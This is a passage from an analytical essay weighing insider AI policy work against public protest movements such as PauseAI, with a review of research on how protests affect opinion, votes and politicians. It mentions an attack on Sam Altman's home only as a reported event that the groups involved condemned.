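Insiders can claim more laws and institutions than the public movement can, but several have proved fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits them with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included transparency rules for AI developers, and with parts of the EU's AI Act of 2024. Trump rescinded the order. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that European lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down the Act's key provisions. The UK's AI Security Institute has lasted better. It recruited technical staff from leading AI companies to test models, and other countries set up similar bodies.

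Insider work can also be cheap. In Canada, one ControlAI employee, Samuel Buteau, assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed the organisation's statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

PauseAI's recent record is mostly activity rather than policy change. Da Rui and Fournes report thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries during one campaign, a German statement signed by 152 professors, and eight MEPs at the Brussels conference. They say the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead members on the AI Act, to suggest restricting development beyond certain capability thresholds. That would be a large change if it became law, but so far it is only a suggestion. But PauseAI has had a tiny fraction of the money that insiders have had.

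Oddly, some of the best evidence that public pressure works comes from Leicht. He attributes the Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws to popular opposition, which Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn channelled. Senators believed the opposition was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. But he also says PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon. If so, voters' anger changed the result with little help from any group an EA donor was likely to fund. The vote left states free to regulate, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws covering the largest AI developers. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to insiders and how much to public pressure.

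### A threat and an attack

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat attributed to a Stop AI member. The incident seemed to illustrate Leicht's warning about guilt by association. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Anyone can post on a public server, and the messages don't show that PauseAI encouraged him or knew of any plan. Within two days police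 also arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

Transformer argued that the attack might have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn anger into political action. It noted that decades of climate activism had not produced the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that another grant to PauseAI would make an attack less likely. A larger group would give frightened people something lawful to do, but it would also reach more of them.

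Careless statements can harm an insider organisation too. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want the labs shut. Da Rui and Fournes say an association with violence would be catastrophic for PauseAI unless the group acted fast.

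### Where the sides part

One disagreement is over whether officials lack arguments or incentives. CeSIA's head estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that by mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and only about three were pushing for safety at some personal sacrifice. If those figures are roughly right, PauseAI's imaginary MEP is unusual, because most politicians don't yet agree with her. That favours funding briefings. But the number of members who had spoken was doubling roughly every five and a half months, so more politicians should soon reach the point where incentives matter. Each group's view also fits the work it does, since CeSIA gives briefings and PauseAI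 organises voters.

Volunteers can sometimes do both public advocacy and insider policy work. A politician's staffer told one PauseAI volunteer in Australia that no constituent had ever raised AI. In Tasmania, a single letter to an MP was enough to get a meeting.

The sides also disagree about whether a public movement can stay focused on extinction risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people will turn out over jobs, children, surveillance and data centres, and that AI safety needs allies with power of their own. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, extinction came last among the public's AI concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, likewise found that jobs and children mobilised people most and existential risk least. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests uniting around opposition to concentrated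 power. Leicht argues that the popular demands would crowd extinction out of whatever law passed.

His advice not to build a movement is partly out of date, because the Irreplaceable coalition has already launched one. Donors who care about extinction now have to decide whether to fund people to raise that concern inside the coalition, support a separate coalition, or stay out. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its factions share the goal of limiting warming, and wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on an equivalent goal.

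A public movement may also take too long to succeed. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from British abolitionism, but 20 years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the ban on the slave trade. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the money would build a large, effective movement in under two years. He also expects a crisis to speed things up, but one recent test was discouraging. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos in 2026, its hacking abilities got officials' attention. CeSIA's head found that many of them considered only cybersecurity or asked whether it was just hype, and admits that CeSIA reacted too slowly. PauseAI used its new rapid-response system, and da Rui and Fournes report that volunteers found the broadcast useful, but they report no change in policy.

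Finally, the sides disagree about whether they help each other. Leicht accepts that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, but only if outsiders can tell the two apart, and he doubts they can in a field with so many shared funders. A critic in the discussion under the PauseAI appeal said that Elmore's personal attacks on people in AI safety made it hard to work with her group. The critic still tells some donors that PauseAI US is a sensible choice if they share its values, but won't donate to it while Elmore is there. Another reader thought it was probably good on balance to have someone confront AI company employees about their choices.

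## What the evidence on protest shows

Researchers have measured how protests affect opinion, votes and politicians, mostly in the United States and Britain. None of them tested the effect of funding by giving money to randomly chosen protest groups, so their results apply to a grant only if it leads to protests that would not have happened anyway.

### Public opinion

*Does Climate Protest Work?* (Bugden, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,421 Americans, some of whom read about climate protests. Democrats and independents who read about a peaceful march became more supportive of the climate movement, compared with a control group. Reading about civil disobedience had that effect only on Democrats. Both effects appeared only among people who were already most certain that humans are changing the climate. Republicans' support did not change, and no group became less supportive.

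Other experiments have found a backlash. Ozden cites *The Activist's Dilemma*, which found that people became less supportive of protesters' goals after learning of extreme but nonviolent actions, such as breaking into an animal-testing facility. The dilemma is that such actions also get the most coverage.

People in these experiments usually see one neutral description, whereas real coverage can be hostile and go on for weeks. Social Change Lab therefore paid YouGov to survey about 2,000 people on each of three dates in 2022: 29 March, before Just Stop Oil began blockading British oil depots; 9 April, during the protests; and 19 April, after most of them. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* (2022), the lab's report, found that support for the group's demands went from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The change was not significant, and the margin of error leaves room for only a very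 small fall. Yet 56% of people opposed the protests and only 18% supported them, so people can apparently dislike protesters without turning against their demands.

The surveys also gave weak evidence of a benefit. The share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. A change as large as the one in the underlying measure would occur by chance about 9% of the time if nothing had really changed. The surveys had no control group, and Extinction Rebellion was protesting in the same weeks. The surveys would also have missed a backlash that took a month to develop.

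A newer British trial, Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used 100 real news articles. They were drawn at random from two years of mainstream reporting, with more widely read articles more likely to be chosen. The trial compared 2,573 people who had just read one article with 649 who had not. Reading an article raised the share who named the environment as a top national problem by 13 points, from 13% among non-readers. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3 points, but the share calling themselves environmentalists fell by 5. These results are preliminary, and nobody knows whether the effect of one article fades by the next day or builds up as people read more of them.

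The best evidence against large effects comes from the United States. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022. About 1,000 people a day answered one of their surveys, some 500,000 in all. They looked for national changes after each wave began, and compared counties with more and less protest. Tweets and web searches about the issue jumped, then returned to normal within two weeks. Policy views and voting intentions barely changed, except after the Black Lives Matter protests that followed George Floyd's death, and even that result was sensitive to the method. The size of the protests doesn't explain the exception, since the 2017 Women's March drew over four million people and had no consistent effect on attitudes.

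Comparing counties misses any effect that spreads through national news, while comparing dates catches it but can't separate a protest from the event that provoked it. Both methods mostly found no effect, so the result is hard to dismiss, at least for short-term attitudes in a polarised country. Protests may still have slower effects. Gethin and Pons cite a study in which the 1970 Earth Day protests raised long-run support for the environment, but only among people who were of school age at the time. A change that slow would come too late for donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

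Big crowds may do more to recruit sympathisers than to change minds. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues found that Germans who learned how many people had marched thought the movement more effective, but kept the same environmental attitudes and voting intentions. That could matter because 73% of British adults think protest rarely or never makes a difference, according to Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*. They tested five messages on about 3,500 people. Only the one about protest's concrete successes led more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, an increase of 2 percentage points.

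### Votes

Places with big protests may already be moving towards the protesters' side, so comparing them with quiet places is weak evidence of what protests achieve. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem by studying how rain affected rallies held by the Tea Party, an American movement for lower taxes and smaller government. On 15 April 2009, the movement held more than 500 rallies, attended by between 440,000 and 810,000 people. Rain kept some people at home, so the paper compared rainy counties with dry ones, after adjusting for how likely rain was in each.

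In the 2010 House elections, the Republican share of the vote was about 1.5 points higher in counties where it stayed dry for the Tea Party rallies of April 2009 than in counties where it rained. If rain mattered only by reducing attendance, an extra 0.1% of the population protesting raised the Republican share by 1.9 points, and each extra protester brought roughly a dozen extra Republican votes. Sunshine may also have made the rallies livelier. If so, the figures per protester are too high, but the estimated effect of a successful rally still holds.

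How the rallies worked matters more to a donor than the size of their effect. Dry weather in 2009 roughly doubled local attendance at the 2010 rallies and increased the number of local organisers by about 13%. The effect on how members of Congress voted also lasted, whereas it should have faded if members had only learned from the rallies what voters already thought. Madestam and colleagues conclude that people met at the rallies and went on to organise. If so, Leicht's worry that foundation money makes public support less informative matters less, and a donor should ask PauseAI how many marchers become organisers.

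The Tea Party had advantages that AI protest groups lack. It pushed one of the two main US parties further in a direction that party already leaned, whereas a voter worried about AI has no obvious party to choose. It was also far bigger. To match it relative to population, a British movement would need about 100,000 to 180,000 people on the streets in one day.

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that nonviolent and violent protest had opposite effects on presidential voting. In counties within 100 miles of a nonviolent protest in the two years before a presidential election, the vote share of Democrats, the party more aligned with civil rights, was about 1.6 percentage points higher than in similar counties. In counties near protests in which protesters used violence, it was 2.2 to 5.4 points lower.

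Wasow also used rain to study the 137 violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. In counties that were at least 90% white, the protests reduced the Democratic vote share that November by an estimated 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain in the days before the assassination, or in the weeks after most of the violence, was not linked to the vote. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the protests, assuming they had reduced the Democratic share by only about 2 points. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, won about 75% of the simulations.

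The estimate for nonviolent protest is less secure, because it relies on matching similar counties and has no equivalent of the rain test. Wasow also found that nonviolent protest got the most favourable coverage when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. Nobody has attacked PauseAI's marches, so they're unlikely to get such sympathetic coverage.

### Politicians

A change in opinion doesn't guarantee a change in policy. Social Change Lab cites a review by Burstein in which public opinion played a significant part in 75% of policy changes, but Wasow cites Gilens and Page, who found that average citizens have little or no independent influence on American policy. So evidence on politicians themselves is valuable.

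Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration, varying how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters appeared. Larger or more united crowds had the most effect on how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. However, the politicians knew they were in a study, and they might not vote as they said they intended to. The result also suggests a trade-off for AI campaigners, because a coalition that includes people worried about jobs, art and water use draws bigger crowds but has a less united message.

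The best experimental evidence on politicians' behavior comes from lobbying by citizens rather than protest. Bergan (2009) had supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire email randomly chosen state legislators, and found that the emails made the legislators more likely to vote for it. Bergan and Cole (2015) ran a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls about an anti-bullying bill raised legislators' support for it by about 12 percentage points.

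These experiments are closer to much of PauseAI's work than any study of marches is, and they make its email tool look more useful than one might expect. But an effect of 12 points is probably too much to hope for on AI, because few people lobby against anti-bullying laws, while a member of Congress who hears from constituents about AI also hears from some of the richest companies in the world.

### The 3.5% figure

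Activists often repeat the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that campaigns succeed once 3.5% of the population takes an active part. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people. The figure comes mostly from campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Such campaigns can win when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders. An AI pause instead needs elected governments to regulate companies and agree terms with rival states.

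Chenoweth later identified two campaigns that mobilized more than 3.5% of the population and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014. Many others succeeded with fewer people. Few campaigns reach 3.5%, and one that does may already have most of the country behind it, so the figure is weak evidence of what recruiting more people would achieve.

Wasow cites Stephan and Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. But Gethin and Pons note that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has since fallen to its lowest in more than a century.

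### Radical flanks

A movement's radical groups may help or harm its moderate ones, an influence researchers call the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. People who also read about a radical group supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less extreme by comparison. This increase came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, rather than radical demands.

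Some evidence from outside experiments suggests that radical protest can increase support for moderate groups. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), published by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest, highlights a study by Ostarek and colleagues (2024), who surveyed the same British adults before and after a week of Just Stop Oil protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify with and support Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, more than before. Something else may have made people notice both groups. Support for climate policies did not change overall.

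Insulate Britain, which blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better home insulation, is the usual example of protest backfiring. Polling afterwards found that many people thought its tactics would turn others against its aims, but this doesn't show that anyone's own view of insulation changed. The Just Stop Oil surveys suggest that people can be wrong about how protest affects others.

Disruptive protest can have harmful effects that opinion surveys don't measure. Ostarek and colleagues report that three Acts of Parliament since 2022 have widened police powers over protest in England and Wales, and that prison sentences for nonviolent protest have become longer and more common. Those police powers also apply to lawful groups.

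The Just Stop Oil result may not apply to AI. British people have known Friends of the Earth for decades, whereas Leicht doubts that outsiders can tell AI groups apart. Wasow's results are another reason not to count on a radical flank to help if its members turn violent.

### Social Change Lab's synthesis and its critics

In 2022 Social Change Lab studied protest movements using literature reviews, its own polling, and interviews with experts and policymakers. It thought most movements achieve little, but it deliberately looked at unusually influential ones, mostly with at least 1,000 active participants, to learn what protest can do at its best. It reported that these movements had shifted public opinion by 2–10% and voting by roughly 1–6 percentage points.

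A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the literature review rated the strength of evidence by counting supportive studies. It rated evidence low with up to two such studies, medium with three to six, and high with seven or more. Under that rule, a tactic with no effect would get a high rating if researchers studied it enough, because about 50 of every 1,000 studies would find a significant result by chance.

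Ozden replied that the team had looked for studies on both sides and should have described its measure as the percentage in favour. The team had identified five sound studies on voting. Four found significant positive effects, and the fifth found them only in some contexts. He put the probability of all five being positive by chance at 0.05 to the fifth power, which he calculated as 0.0003%. The correct figure is about 0.00003%.

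Neither number is much evidence that protest works, though the smaller one looks more favorable. The calculation assumes that the studies are independent and that journals publish null results as readily as positive ones. If researchers ran 100 studies of a useless tactic and published only the significant ones, readers would see about five studies, all positive. Ozden acknowledged some publication bias.

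The commenter also thought the YouGov surveys could miss a backlash, because big protests remind people that caring about the climate is respectable, and people might then claim more concern than they feel. Ozden answered that hardly anyone approved of these protests, so any social pressure would more likely lead people to understate their concern. The commenter replied that people can dislike protesters and still want to seem concerned about the climate. That reply seems right, though Ozden had already given the surveys little weight.

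A third objection was that Social Change Lab had picked influential movements and then measured their influence. Ozden said the team had excluded no study for finding no effect, and that academics rarely study small protests. The commenter accepted this but still thought the conclusions were overconfident. Gethin and Pons later included every major American movement they could identify over five years, and most of the effects disappeared, which supports the commenter's caution.

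### What carries over to AI

No study has yet measured how an AI protest affected public opinion, votes or policy. Social Change Lab wrote in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was virtually no empirical research even on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

Research has begun to test which messages about AI move people to act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Transformer reported other research by the group, which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. These results can help groups recruit, but they don't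 show what the recruits would achieve.

The climate studies suggest that protest is better at getting people to think about an issue than at changing their opinion of it. That could suit AI advocacy, because most people already favour regulation but few rank AI among their main concerns. But attention fades quickly, so a group would need to turn two weeks of interest into lasting membership, as the Tea Party did.

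Academics who study movements think tactics should depend on public support. In Social Change Lab's *Expert survey on social movements and protest*, 69% of 120 social and political scientists thought disruption was effective for issues with high awareness and high support, but only 30% did when awareness was high and support was low. They also rated the ability to mobilise and grow quickly after outside events as the most important organisational factor in success. This supports PauseAI's argument for building a network before a crisis, although these academics may overrate movements.

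Protest slowed the adoption of genetically modified crops in the European Union, which approved no new ones from the late 1990s until 2004. *Go Mobilize* draws lessons from that campaign for pausing AI, based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. Its author, who has joined AI protests, is less confident about the lessons for AI, which rest on about ten more hours. Activists had been organising since the 1980s, so they were ready when events in 1997 and 1998 caught the public's attention. But Europe could refuse these crops while American farmers went on planting them, and an AI pause in one region would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

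Opponents of data centres have had the clearest successes of any AI-related protest so far. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, and local opposition had stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Most of these campaigners worried about water, electricity bills and noise, and they asked local officials to refuse a particular building. A company that loses in one county can often build in another, so the effect on AI development is probably much smaller than one would guess from the dollar figure.
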